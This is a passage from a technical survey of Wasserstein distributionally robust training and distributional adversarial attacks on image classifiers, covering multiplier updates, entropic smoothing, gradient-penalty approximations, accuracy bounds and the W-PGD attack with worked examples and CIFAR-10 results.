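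2. Choose weights for the images in the batch that maximise the weighted loss, with a divergence of at most γ = 0.1 from equal weights.
3. Update the network on the weighted loss.

The approximation computes the perturbations before the weights. In the exact dual, an image with twice the average weight would move as if its loss were twice as steep, because any increase in its loss counts double. The approximate attack does not use the weights when perturbing images, so its λ generally differs from the optimal multiplier of the full problem. The paper does not report a starting value or a step size for λ.

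The following results are for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. HR training is an earlier method by Bennouna and co-authors that also allows for statistical error. "Best" is the highest accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack at any point in training, and "final" is the accuracy after 200 epochs.

| Method | Unperturbed images | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 84.8% | 52.9% | 45.2% |
| Learned λ | 83.9% | 53.2% | 46.6% |
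| HR training | 84.0% | 51.2% | 47.3% |
| Learned λ with reweighting | 83.3% | 52.0% | 48.6% |

Reweighting halves the drop in accuracy from the best network to the final one. But the best network from each run is slightly more accurate without reweighting, at least against this attack. Reweighting has a clearer advantage against AutoAttack, where accuracy is 44.1% with reweighting, 42.8% with a learned λ alone and 41.6% with PGD training.

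The experiments also partly check the gains that Bui and colleagues reported, using three runs per method and a different learning rate. Learning λ raised the best accuracy by only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and not at all on CIFAR-100, although the final accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 1.4 points. For TRADES, both gains were 0.1 points. So the benefit of learning λ seems to depend heavily on the training setup.

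Learning λ made each pass through the data 12% slower than PGD training, 70.5 seconds instead of 63.1. Reweighting added another 0.6 seconds.

Liu and colleagues also prove that the robust training loss exceeds the expected loss on new data with high probability. The bound requires

γ > m log(4/ρ)/n,

where m is the number of balls of radius ρ needed to cover the space of images. For γ = 0.1, 50,000 training images and a Wasserstein radius of 8/255 with p = 1, ρ is at most 0.016. Fewer than about 900 balls would then have to cover every possible image, each ball containing only images within 0.016 of its centre in every pixel. The authors point out that natural images occupy far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, about 26 for CIFAR-10, but covering a set of even 26 dimensions this finely normally takes vastly more balls. The theorem explains why reweighting might help, but gives no usable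 guarantee at this scale.

### Entropic smoothing

The search for λ is difficult partly because each image has to choose a single best perturbation. Entropic smoothing replaces this choice by a weighted average over many candidates. Let Q_x scatter points z around x with density proportional to exp(−‖z − x‖^p/s), where s > 0 sets the amount of smoothing. The smoothed surrogate is

φ_{λ,s}(x) = λs log E_{z∼Q_x}[ exp( J(z, y)/(λs) ) ].

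The adversary now starts with a distribution of points around each image and shifts probability towards those with a high loss. The optimal weights are proportional to exp(J(z, y)/(λs)). Under mild conditions, as s tends to zero, all the weight goes to the best perturbation and the formula reduces to the original surrogate.

The derivative in λ keeps its form, but the transport cost becomes s times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reweighted cloud and Q_x. It equals

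δ^p − ( average reweighted loss − average φ_{λ,s} )/λ.

The weights change gradually with λ, so the transport cost no longer jumps. In the four-image example, each budget that the adversary can use up would have a matching λ.

For the two-point example the integral has a closed form:

φ_{λ,s}(x) = λx²/(λ − 1) + (λs/2) log( λ/(λ − 1) ).

The first term is the original surrogate. At δ = 0.5 and s = 0.1, the second term raises the optimal λ only from 3 to 3.02, so a small amount of smoothing barely changes the answer, at least in a problem this simple.

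Wang, Gao and Xie call the resulting method Sinkhorn distributionally robust optimisation, after the Sinkhorn distance, which adds an entropy term to the transport cost. They search for λ by bisection and train with stochastic gradients at each fixed λ. The Python library skwdro, by Vincent, Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, uses a related smoothing and lets users train robust models through the interfaces of scikit-learn and PyTorch.

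Sampling removes the need for gradient ascent, but the logarithm of a sample average is biased low by Jensen's inequality, so a certificate computed from few samples may fall below the true bound. The estimate is also very noisy at small λ. If two candidates differ in loss by 5, with s = 0.05 and λ = 1, their weights differ by a factor of e^100, so one sample effectively determines the average.

High dimension makes this worse. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and an l_2 step in a random direction typically changes the loss, to first order, by about 1/55 as much as a step of the same length along the gradient, so plain sampling will miss most adversarial images. Drawing more samples near the gradient direction and correcting their weights can help, but this brings back much of the dependence on a gradient-based attack.

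### When the update goes wrong

The update of λ relies on a near-optimal attack. It lowers λ when the transport cost is below the budget, whether because λ is too large or because the attack has stalled. In the ReLU example from the previous section, gradient ascent never leaves the data point, so λ falls to zero, although the correct multiplier for a budget of 0.25 is 1. Something similar may have happened in the synthetic experiment of Bui and colleagues, where points far from the decision boundary hardly moved. Random starting points and occasional checks with a stronger attack reduce this risk.

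An attack can also overshoot the best perturbation, which makes the update raise λ too much. In both cases, the average transport cost may still match the budget even though λ differs from the true slope of the worst-case loss.

Estimating the mean transport cost from batches adds noise to λ. In the two-point example at λ = 3, the two points have transport costs of 0.01 and 0.49, so the mean cost over a batch of 128 random draws has a standard deviation of 0.021, about 8% of the budget. With a step size of α = 4, this makes λ fluctuate by about 0.085 around the optimum. Dividing the step size by ten reduces the fluctuation to 0.02, but λ then takes ten times as long to come down from 11.

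The noise is much greater when a few images use most of the budget, as they can at p = 1. In the earlier logistic example, 1% of the mass moves a distance of 50. A batch of 128 contains none of the points that move 28% of the time, and the standard deviation of its mean cost is 88% of the budget. Averaging the costs of many batches before updating λ reduces the noise but makes λ slower to adjust.

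Slow updates to λ matter because training changes the network. Suppose training halves the loss in the two-point example to x²/2. The optimal λ at δ = 0.5 falls from 3 to 1.5, but while λ is still 3, the attack reaches a radius of only 0.2. If training instead doubles the loss to 2x², the attack at λ = 3 reaches a radius of 2, four times the intended 0.5.

The lag can be long when λ has to fall, because each update can lower it by at most the step size times the budget. At a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 0.01, lowering λ by 1 takes at least 3,200 batches, or about eight passes through 50,000 images in batches of 128. Dividing the derivative by the budget before each update keeps this limit from depending on the units of distance.

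## Replacing the multiplier with input gradients

For a small radius, we can skip the searches for λ and for perturbed images. The loss is almost linear in the pixels close to an image, and we can solve the dual problem in closed form when the loss is linear. The solution needs only the gradients of the loss with respect to the input, which we can compute with one backward pass through the network.

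### The closed form for order 2

Let g be the gradient of the loss at x, and replace J(x', y) by its linear approximation J(x, y) + ⟨g, x' − x⟩. A perturbation of length t can raise the linearised loss by at most t‖g‖_∗, so for p = 2 the adversary maximises

t‖g‖_∗ − λt².

The best length is t = ‖g‖_∗/(2λ), and the surrogate becomes J(x, y) + ‖g‖_∗²/(4λ). Write Υ for the root mean square of ‖g‖_∗ over the data, the gradient sensitivity. The dual problem is then

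minimise over λ > 0: λδ² + E_P[J] + Υ²/(4λ).

Its derivative is δ² − Υ²/(4λ²), which is zero at

λ = Υ/(2δ), and V(δ) ≈ V(0) + δΥ.

Substituting this λ into the best length gives a move of δ‖g‖_∗/Υ for each image, which no longer contains the multiplier. If two images have gradient norms of 1 and 7, then Υ = 5, and at δ = 0.5 they move by 0.1 and 0.7. The predicted rise in the average loss is 2.5.

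### Other orders and the pointwise limit

The same steps work for every p > 1. Maximising t‖g‖_∗ − λt^p gives t = (‖g‖_∗/(pλ))^(q−1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Setting the average of t^p equal to δ^p then gives

λ ≈ Υ/(pδ^(p−1)), with Υ = (E_P‖g‖_∗^q)^(1/q),

and a displacement of δ(‖g‖_∗/Υ)^(q−1). The predicted worst-case loss is V(0) + δΥ at every order, but Υ itself depends on the order through q. The table continues the example with gradient norms of 1 and 7 and δ = 0.5.

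| Order p | q | Υ | λ | Move of the flatter image | Move of the steeper image | Predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 5.56 | 5.24 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 2.78 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 4/3 | 4.39 | 8.79 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 2.20 |
| ∞ | 1 | 4 | none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

As p grows, q − 1 tends to zero, and in the limit every image with a non-zero gradient moves by the full δ, as it should under a pointwise attack. Υ becomes the average of the gradient norms. A practical advantage of working directly with the displacements is that they have a useful limit, while the multiplier, as an earlier section showed, does not. In the l_∞ norm, the limiting attack is the fast gradient sign method, one of the oldest attacks on neural networks.

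### A proof without the dual

*Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues, 2020) proves the expansion without duality. For a fixed network, the proof has two parts.

The proof of the upper bound starts from any transport plan within the budget. The rise in loss from x to x' equals the gradient times the displacement, integrated along the line between them. Hölder's inequality bounds the average of this product by the L^q average of the gradient norms times the L^p average of the displacements, and the second factor is at most δ. As δ shrinks, the points on the line converge to x and the first factor converges to Υ.

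The lower bound comes from moving each x by δ(‖g‖_∗/Υ)^(q−1) in the direction that increases the loss fastest. The mean p-th power of the distance moved is δ^p, so the shifted distribution stays within the Wasserstein ball of radius δ. The rise in expected loss divided by δ tends to Υ as δ → 0.

The full theorem also covers training. When the worst-case loss is minimised over the weights, its slope at δ = 0 equals the lowest Υ among all weights that minimise the ordinary loss. Bartl and colleagues point out that, for small δ, optimising over all weights therefore brings no first-order gain over choosing the best of these minimisers. Robust training at a tiny radius thus mainly selects the model with the lowest Υ among those with equal ordinary loss.

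The theorem assumes that:

- p lies strictly between 1 and infinity, and the data have a finite p-th moment;
- the gradient of the loss is continuous and grows no faster than a constant times 1 + |x|^(p−1);
- the inputs form a closed convex set whose boundary has probability zero;
- the dual norm is strictly convex, which makes the best direction unique;
- minimising weights exist for small δ and have limit points among the ordinary minimisers as δ shrinks.

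Image classifiers can violate several of these conditions. Any image with a fully black or fully white pixel lies on the boundary of the allowed inputs, and the formula can then overstate the slope. For example, if the input must lie between 0 and 1, the only data point is 0 and the loss is 1 − x, then Υ is 1 but no perturbation raises the loss. Cross-entropy has no minimiser when the network can separate the training data perfectly, because larger weights keep lowering it. The l_∞ norm fails the strict convexity condition, since its dual is l_1. This does not affect the slope, because moving a pixel with zero gradient in either direction does not change the first-order gain.

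### Weaker assumptions and a weaker promise

Bai and colleagues apply the theorem to neural networks and assume only that the loss is Lipschitz in the input. A Lipschitz constant L limits what the adversary can gain from long jumps. Moving a share ε of the mass a distance D uses εD^p of the budget δ^p, so ε is at most (δ/D)^p and the gain is at most LD(δ/D)^p. For p > 1 this bound shrinks faster than δ, so only short moves matter to first order. The Lipschitz constant replaces local gradients when p = 1 because the gain can then be as large as Lδ however far the mass travels.

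The loss must still be differentiable at the data points. With the loss |x| and all the data at zero, the worst-case loss is δ, but the loss has no gradient at zero from which to compute the slope. For a ReLU network this is a small restriction, since an image would have to lie exactly on a kink to violate it.

Sinha and colleagues need a stronger smoothness assumption than the sensitivity theorem does, because their search for the worst perturbation is strongly concave only if the gradient is Lipschitz. For example, with the loss |x|^(3/2), all the data at zero and p = 2, the penalised loss has two maxima, at ±0.5625/λ², for every positive λ, so no multiplier makes the search concave. The sensitivity theorem still applies. The gradient at zero is zero, so Υ = 0, and the true worst-case loss, δ^(3/2), does shrink faster than δ as δ goes to zero.

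The sensitivity theorem requires weaker assumptions because its conclusion is weaker. Strong concavity guarantees that gradient ascent finds the worst perturbation at a specific λ. The sensitivity theorem describes only a limit and gives no radius below which the approximation is good.

A bound on curvature supplies such a radius. Suppose that the gradient changes by at most L per unit of Euclidean distance and that p ≥ 2. The linear approximation is then wrong by at most L/2 times the squared displacement, and the mean squared displacement is at most δ². If pixel limits do not bind, this gives

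|V(δ) − V(0) − δΥ| ≤ Lδ²/2.

The error is at most a fraction Lδ/(2Υ) of the predicted rise δΥ. At order 2, the closed-form multiplier Υ/(2δ) exceeds the concavity threshold L/2 exactly when δ < Υ/L. So whenever the estimated λ is large enough for Sinha's search to be reliable, the error is less than half the predicted rise.

### Fixing the price or fixing the radius

The closed form makes it easy to compare training at a fixed λ with training at a fixed δ. The comparison is a calculation from the linearised dual, not a theorem from the papers discussed here. At order 2, the two training objectives are approximately

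- E_P[J] + Υ²/(4λ) for a fixed multiplier, and
- E_P[J] + δΥ for a fixed radius.

Fixing λ penalises the mean squared gradient norm, and fixing δ penalises the square root of that mean. For general p, the fixed-λ penalty is Υ^q/(q(pλ)^(q−1)), so the gradient norm is raised to the power q instead of 2.

With a fixed multiplier, the incentive to flatten the network weakens as the network becomes flatter. As Υ decreases, the fixed-radius penalty falls at the constant rate δ, while the fixed-multiplier penalty falls at the rate Υ/(2λ), which is the implied radius. At λ = 2, if training cuts Υ from 2 to 0.5, the implied radius falls from 0.5 to 0.125. To keep the radius at 0.5, λ would have to fall to 0.5.

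Suppose, for illustration, that training starts at Υ = 2 and each unit reduction in Υ adds 0.3 to the ordinary loss. At a fixed radius of 0.5, reducing Υ always lowers the total objective, so training drives Υ to zero. With λ fixed at 2, the implied radius also starts at 0.5, but it shrinks as Υ falls. Training stops at Υ = 1.2, where the implied radius is 0.3 and any further reduction would raise the ordinary loss by more than it lowers the penalty. The same difference appears in statistics between an unsquared penalty, which can push a quantity all the way to zero, and a squared one, which only shrinks it.

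This also explains why the same multiplier moved the images least on the network that Sinha and colleagues trained with their own method. Its loss was the flattest, and the linear formula predicts a radius proportional to Υ.

A fixed λ has a computational advantage because the mean squared gradient norm is an average over images, so a random batch gives an unbiased estimate of it and of its derivative with respect to the weights. The square root of a batch average, however, underestimates Υ on average, by Jensen's inequality, and the bias is largest when a few images have very steep gradients.

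### Gradient penalties as robust training

Robust training acts approximately like ordinary training with a penalty on how strongly the loss varies with the input. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt call this link "variation regularisation" in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017).

Linear regression is a case in which the penalty can be checked against an exact answer. Take the squared error (y − ⟨a, x⟩)², let the adversary move x but not y, and write E for the mean squared error on the data. Bartl and colleagues quote a result by Blanchet, Kang and Murthy that the worst-case loss at order 2 is

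V(δ) = (√E + δ‖a‖_∗)².

The input gradient is −2(y − ⟨a, x⟩)a, so Υ = 2√E‖a‖_∗, and the linear approximation omits only the term δ²‖a‖_∗². If the transport cost uses the l_∞ norm, ‖a‖_∗ is the sum of the absolute coefficients, and robust regression becomes the square-root LASSO, a standard method that sets some coefficients to zero. Bartl and colleagues also derive how the best coefficients change as δ grows from zero. In a simulated regression with ten variables and 2,000 observations, they find that their formula fits the exact solutions remarkably well.

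For training neural networks, *On the Regularized Risk of Distributionally Robust Learning over Deep Neural Networks* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2021) gives a more useful result than the slope theorem of Bartl and colleagues. The paper proves that for p between 2 and infinity, the worst-case loss equals V(0) + δΥ with an error of order δ², uniformly over all weights. A network that minimises this penalised loss therefore comes within order δ² of the lowest possible worst-case loss. The slope theorem doesn't give this error bound for weights far from the ordinary minimisers.

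Replacing the multiplier with input gradients requires the stronger assumption that a single constant bounds the loss's second derivatives in the input for all weights. This excludes ReLU networks, and for smooth networks it generally requires bounded weights. The lower limit on p also matters. For example, with the loss x² on the real line and p = 1.5, the second derivative is bounded, but the loss grows faster than the transport cost, so the worst-case loss is infinite at every positive radius.

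García Trillos and García Trillos also consider replacing the radius with a fixed-weight penalty on W_p^p. They note that the two problems may well differ without convexity, but that the same approximation steps would lead to a very similar regularised problem. By the calculation above, the two regularised problems differ in the power of the gradient term.

Their algorithms come from treating a residual network, in which each layer adds a small change to its input, as a differential equation whose time variable is depth. Training then becomes a control problem. Backpropagation solves a second equation that runs from the output back to the input, and its final value is minus the input gradient. To penalise that gradient, training must steer both equations at once, which doubles the number of state variables, whatever the dimension of the images. The optimality conditions lead to a family of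 training methods that includes double backpropagation. In its basic form, this older method works as follows:

1. Run the network forwards and compute the loss.
2. Run backpropagation to the input and compute the norm of the gradient.
3. Differentiate the loss plus the penalty with respect to the weights, which means running backpropagation through the second step as well.

At p = ∞ the penalty is δ times the average gradient norm, so ordinary stochastic gradient descent works without bias. At finite p, Υ depends on the whole dataset. Bai and colleagues propose to compute it once per pass through the data and to use

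δ Υ^(1−q) × average over the batch of ‖g‖_∗^(q−1) ∇_w‖g‖_∗

as the penalty's contribution to the weight update. They did not test this method.

For p = 2, the factor in front is δ/Υ, and a fixed multiplier gives 1/(2λ) in its place. The two agree when λ = Υ/(2δ). Between updates of Υ, the proposed method is therefore the linearised form of fixed-λ training, with λ reset to this value after each pass. Compared with the gradual updates in the previous section, resetting λ removes the step size and most of the lag, but it ignores curvature.

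### How wrong the approximation can be

In the two-point example with loss x², the optimal λ is exactly 1 + 1/δ and V(δ) = (1 + δ)². The gradients at 0.2 and 1.4 are 0.4 and 2.8, so Υ = 2 and the estimated multiplier is 1/δ.

| Radius δ | Estimated λ | Optimal λ | Predicted V | Exact V | Radius reached by a full search at the estimated λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 11 | 1.2 | 1.21 | 0.11 |
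| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | unbounded |

At δ = 1, the estimated λ equals the threshold at which the penalty no longer outgrows the loss, and the inner maximum is infinite. At δ = 0.5, a full search with λ = 2 moves the data twice as far as intended. The dual bound at that λ is 2.5, which is valid but loose.

The closed-form displacements are nevertheless exact at every radius in this example. They move the points by 0.2δ and 1.4δ, as the optimal adversary does, so evaluating the loss at the moved points gives the exact V. The curvature is the same at both points, so it affects them equally and leaves the best division of the budget unchanged. In general the displacements contain errors too, but the example suggests using the closed form for the displacements and evaluating the true loss at the moved points instead of trusting V(0) + δΥ. A full search that uses the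 estimated λ also needs a check on how far the images move.

A second-order term corrects the multiplier. Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, derives an expansion that, for p = 2 and an ordinary expected loss, reads

V(δ) ≈ V(0) + δΥ + (δ²/2) E_P[T·HT].

Here T = g/Υ is the displacement per unit of radius and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Since dV/dδ = 2δλ, the matching estimate of the multiplier is

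λ ≈ Υ/(2δ) + E_P[T·HT]/2.

In the two-point example the correction is exactly 1, which turns the estimates 10, 2 and 1 into the optimal 11, 3 and 2. Computing T·HT requires one extra derivative of the gradient along T, but not the full matrix H. The theorem assumes data without point masses, gradients bounded away from zero and a form of strong concavity, so it covers neither this example nor a network evaluated on a finite set of images.

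In a numerical test, Sauldubois finds that the linear approximation differs significantly from the true value beyond a radius of 0.25, while the second-order versions stay close to it. This threshold is not a general rule, because the radius depends on the units of the data and the test used a small two-dimensional problem.

The curvature of the loss also determines whether the linear formula V(0) + δΥ overestimates or underestimates the worst case. If the loss is concave in the input, it lies below its tangents, so the formula is an upper bound at every radius. If the loss is convex, shifting the inputs along the gradients raises it by at least the predicted amount, so the formula underestimates the worst case as long as pixel limits do not bind. Cross-entropy is convex in the network's scores, and a ReLU network's scores are linear in the input within each cell, so the loss is convex there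 and the formula overstates robustness.

Bai and colleagues compare the first-order prediction with the worst-case loss on two wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. One comparison uses cross-entropy and pointwise l_∞ attacks with radii from 1/255 to 10/255. The other uses l_2 attacks of order 2 with radii from 1/16 to 10/16, and a loss called ReDLR, which is zero for misclassified images and becomes more negative as the correct label's score rises further above the next highest score. They plot the results as curves and give no table of errors. They warn that larger radii are likely to leave the linear range, and report that 8/255, the standard benchmark radius for CIFAR-10, is already outside it for most networks, and that the formula underestimates the loss there.

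The error can be far larger when a network is very confident. Take a single data point at x = 0.1 with the loss log(1 + e^(−100x)). The gradient there has size 0.0045, so at δ = 0.2 the predicted rise is 0.0009, but moving the point to −0.1 raises the loss to 10. The loss is almost flat at the data point and starts to rise steeply 0.1 away. Training with a gradient penalty only at the data points can flatten the loss there without moving the steep region. Υ would then indicate better robustness, although attacks would be no less effective.

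### Estimating adversarial accuracy without an attack

Users of a classifier usually care about accuracy more than loss. Bai and colleagues use Υ to estimate how much accuracy an attack can destroy. Let A be the accuracy on unperturbed images and A_δ the adversarial accuracy at radius δ. Let J_right and J_wrong be the average losses on the images that the network classifies correctly and incorrectly before the attack. If newly misclassified images have an average loss of J_wrong and the rest keep at least their old averages, then every point of lost accuracy raises the overall loss by at least J_wrong − J_right points. The total rise cannot exceed V(δ) − V(0), so

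A − A_δ ≤ (V(δ) − V(0))/(J_wrong − J_right) ≈ δΥ/(J_wrong − J_right).

Bai and colleagues state this as a lower bound on the ratio A_δ/A, with an error that shrinks faster than δ. They replace V(δ) with two estimates, V(0) + δΥ and the loss after a single gradient step, and report the lower of the two resulting bounds. The accuracy after that step gives an upper bound, as the accuracy under any attack does.

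In an invented example with A = 90%, J_right = 0.2, J_wrong = 2.2, Υ = 5 and δ = 8/255, the predicted rise in loss is 0.157 and the estimated loss of accuracy is at most 7.8 percentage points. The calculation requires only these few inputs.

The method is fast. The table gives the average time in seconds for a batch of 100 images at a pointwise l_∞ radius of 8/255, for networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust classifiers.

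| Architecture | AutoAttack | Both limits |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 197 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-18 | 175 | 0.49 |
| ResNet-50 | 271 | 0.17 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 401 | 0.55 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 456 | 0.53 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2,369 | 1.46 |

The limits are about 360 to 1,600 times faster to compute. Bai and colleagues tested them on 60 networks for l_∞ attacks and 20 for l_2 attacks. They judge the lower limit reliable at small radii. For distributional attacks of order 2, the gap between the two limits varies considerably between networks.

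At 8/255, the lower limit for some networks exceeds the accuracy ratio that AutoAttack finds. The limit is definitely wrong in these cases, because AutoAttack produces actual adversarial images, so the true ratio can't be higher than the one it finds. Bai and colleagues attribute the failures to the linear approximation.

The theorem's assumptions are another possible cause. The first is that the classifier gets some images right and some wrong under every allowed attack. The second is that the distributions of correctly and incorrectly classified images each change by less than first order in δ under every allowed attack. The paper interprets this second assumption as well-separated classes, but taken literally it almost never holds. An adversary can shift all correctly classified images by δ without changing any label, which moves their distribution by δ.

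For a finite set of images with none on the decision boundary, the theorem's conclusion still holds, but for a simpler reason. When δ is small enough, a pointwise adversary can't cause any new misclassifications, and an adversary of finite order p > 1 can move only a share of mass proportional to δ^p across the boundary. The lost accuracy is then negligible compared with δ, and the inequality holds almost trivially if J_wrong exceeds J_right. This doesn't guarantee that the inequality holds at the radii people test.

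An invented example shows that the limit can fail even with no linearisation error. One of three images is misclassified and has loss 0. The other two lie 0.1 and 0.9 from the decision boundary, with losses of −0.1 and −0.9 that rise by 1 per unit of distance until they reach 0. These losses imitate the ReDLR loss. A pointwise attack with δ = 0.1 raises the average loss from −0.333 to −0.267, which matches the gradient estimate exactly, and the formula then gives 80% as the minimum share of accuracy that survives. Only 50% survives, because the attack pushes the nearer image onto the boundary, which counts as misclassified. The formula is wrong here because it assumes that a lost image has an average margin, while the attack succeeds first on the images with the smallest margins.

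Cross-entropy adds a further difficulty because an image that has just crossed the boundary can have a loss as low as log 2, or 0.69, since its correct label may still have a probability of one half. In the calculation with A = 90%, replacing J_wrong = 2.2 with 0.69 raises the estimated drop in accuracy from 7.8 to about 32 points.

Bai and colleagues also extend their limits to unseen data. Their guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 2K exp(−Kε^n m). Here m is the smaller of the numbers of training and test images, n is the number of pixel values, and K is a constant that depends on n and p. For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072 and m is 10,000. With ε = 8/255, ε^n is about 10^(−4,618), so the guarantee is uninformative unless K is astronomically large.

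To improve the lower limit, Bai and colleagues replace the linear estimate of V(δ) with the loss reached by a multi-step attack. Five steps take about five times as long as the one-step limit, and fifty steps take about fifty times as long. This reduces the linearisation error, but it would not help in the three-image example, where the estimate of V(δ) was already exact. The limits are best used to screen many networks quickly at small radii, with a real attack on any network whose robustness matters.

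## Distributional attacks that use input gradients

The accuracy limits in the previous section can fail, so a serious robustness test has to produce images that the network misclassifies. With a finite order p, the attack must also divide one budget among all test images. Zheng, Chen and Ren's distributionally adversarial attack (2019) perturbs the images jointly but keeps each within the same l_∞ distance, so it cannot transfer unused budget from one image to another. Bai and colleagues removed that restriction and used the resulting attack, W-PGD, to test the networks on RobustBench.

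### One gradient step for the whole test set

W-PGD stands for Wasserstein projected gradient descent. It takes the gradient-scaled move from the previous section in many small steps. Let g be the loss gradient at the current perturbed image x', and let h(g) be the direction of unit length in which the loss rises fastest to first order. Each step is

x' ← proj( x' + α (‖g‖_∗/Υ)^(q−1) h(g) ),

where α is the step size. The attack recomputes Υ at every step from the gradients of all test images.

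The projection keeps the test set within the radius. Let R be the radius that the perturbed images have reached, (average of ‖x' − x‖^p)^(1/p). If R exceeds δ, every image moves back towards its original by the same factor:

x' ← x + (δ/R)(x' − x).

At each step, the attack must compute the gradients for all the images before it can change any of them. Bai and colleagues use 50 steps on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and report that their attacks took 1 to 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

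The Wasserstein distance can match a perturbed image with a different original if that makes the distance smaller. Finding the best matching takes a lot of computation, so the experiments pair each image with its own perturbed version. This can only overstate the distance, so the attack never exceeds its budget. The pairing is optimal whenever each image moves less than half the distance to the nearest other test image with the same label.

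For p = 2 and the l_2 norm, if pixel limits do not bind, W-PGD is ordinary projected gradient ascent on the whole test set, treated as a single large image. The displacements of all N images form one vector, and the budget limits its length to δ√N. Each step follows the gradient of the average loss, and the rescaling finds the nearest point within the limit.

The multiplier does not appear in the algorithm, but we can recover it from the result. If the attack converges, each displacement is proportional to the gradient at the perturbed image, and λ = Υ/(2δ), where Υ is computed at the perturbed images. In the two-point example with squared loss and δ = 0.5, the perturbed points 0.3 and 2.1 have gradients of 0.6 and 4.2, so Υ = 3 and λ = 3, which is the exact value. The gradients at the original points gave an estimate of 2.

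At p = ∞ in the l_∞ norm, a single step with α = δ is the fast gradient sign method, and many smaller steps give the standard PGD attack, provided the projection clips each pixel change separately. Rescaling all the perturbations in the test set by the largest one would also shrink those that were still within the limit.

### Losses that waste the budget

If images share a budget, perturbing an image after the network has misclassified it uses up budget that could have gone to other images. This does no harm in a pointwise attack, because each image has its own budget.

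With cross-entropy loss, W-PGD tends to concentrate its perturbations on images that the classifier already gets wrong, because the loss gradient is usually larger there. In a classifier with two labels, let m be the score of the correct label minus the score of the other. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to m has magnitude 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.047 at m = 3 and 0.953 at m = −3. Suppose that 90% of the images have m = 3, the other 10% have m = −3, and all scores respond equally strongly to the pixels. At p = 2, the misclassified 10% then account for 98% of the transport cost of W-PGD's first step.

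The difference of logits ratio, or DLR loss, is one of the losses used in AutoAttack. Let z_y be the score of the correct label and z_(1), z_(2) and z_(3) the three highest scores in order. For a correctly classified image the loss is

−(z_y − z_(2))/(z_(1) − z_(3)),

which lies between −1 and 0. For a misclassified image it is (z_(1) − z_y)/(z_(1) − z_(3)), which has no upper limit. If three wrong labels score 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8 and the correct label scores 0, the loss is 10. Bringing the three wrong scores closer together raises it further without causing a single new error. An attack on the average DLR loss can therefore gain more from one lost image than from pushing several others across the boundary.

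Bai and colleagues therefore use the ReDLR (rectified DLR) loss from the previous section, which sets the DLR loss to zero for misclassified images. An image that starts out misclassified then has zero gradient, so the attack uses no budget on it. The table gives the average accuracy of leading RobustBench networks under each attack.

| Norm and radius | AutoAttack, p = ∞ | W-PGD with cross-entropy, p = 2 | W-PGD with DLR, p = 2 | W-PGD with ReDLR, p = 2 |
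|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_∞, 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| l_2, 1/2 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

The p = ∞ ball lies inside the p = 2 ball of the same radius, so the p = 2 adversary could copy AutoAttack and bring the average accuracy down to 57.66%. An attack that leaves it at 61.32% or 79.00% has missed stronger perturbations within its budget, so the 79.00% does not mean that the networks withstand distributional attacks better than pointwise ones. With ReDLR, the accuracy falls below the pointwise figure in both norms, by 12 and 14 points. But like the result of any attack, 45.46% is only an upper bound on the true adversarial accuracy.

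### The best allocation for misclassification

An attacker who wants errors rather than a high loss does best with the greedy rule from earlier sections, which moves images to their nearest misclassified inputs, starting with those that have the shortest distance D to move. Moving an image is worthwhile as long as λD^p is at most 1.

Suppose five correctly classified images lie at distances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 from their nearest misclassified inputs, and the radius is δ = 2.

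| Order p | Total budget | Costs of flipping | What the adversary flips | Accuracy | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | at most 2 for each image | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | the first two images | 0.6 | none |
| 2 | 5 × 4 = 20 | 1, 4, 9, 16, 36 | three images and 3/8 of the fourth | 0.325 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | the first four images | 0.2 | between 1/6 and 1/4 |

At p = 2, flipping the first three images uses 14 units of the budget, and the remaining 6 are enough to flip 6/16 of the fourth image's mass. At the optimal λ, the penalty for flipping the fourth image equals the gain, so λ × 16 = 1. At p = 1, flipping the first four images uses the whole budget, so any λ low enough to include the fourth image and high enough to exclude the fifth is optimal.

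W-PGD does much worse on the same five images. Suppose the loss is minus the distance to the boundary and zero beyond it, which imitates ReDLR, and the steps are small. At first all five images move at the same speed. The first stops after moving 1 and the second after moving 2. The other three continue until they have moved √5 ≈ 2.24, when the total squared distance reaches the budget of 1 + 4 + 15 = 20. Accuracy is 0.6, the same as under a pointwise attack, because three quarters of the budget has gone to images that never reach the boundary.

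Further steps do not fix this. The three unflipped images move forward a little, and the rescaling then pulls back all five, including the two that had crossed the decision boundary. Those two may return to the correct side, where their gradients become nonzero and they cross again. With ReDLR the attack therefore may not converge, and its final accuracy can depend on the step size. Gradients in a real network vary from image to image, so the outcome is rarely this poor, but the example supports Le and colleagues' objection to shrinking every perturbation by the same factor.

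W-PGD also moves each image as a whole and cannot split its weight between different perturbations, but this restriction matters little. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) proves in a financial setting that, for a Lipschitz loss, the restriction lowers the worst-case loss by less than first order in δ. This result does not apply to the error rate, which jumps at the decision boundary. But the best allocation for the error rate splits at most one image, so on a test set of 10,000 images the restriction lowers the worst-case error rate by at most 0.01 percentage points.

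### Testing W-PGD with published accuracies

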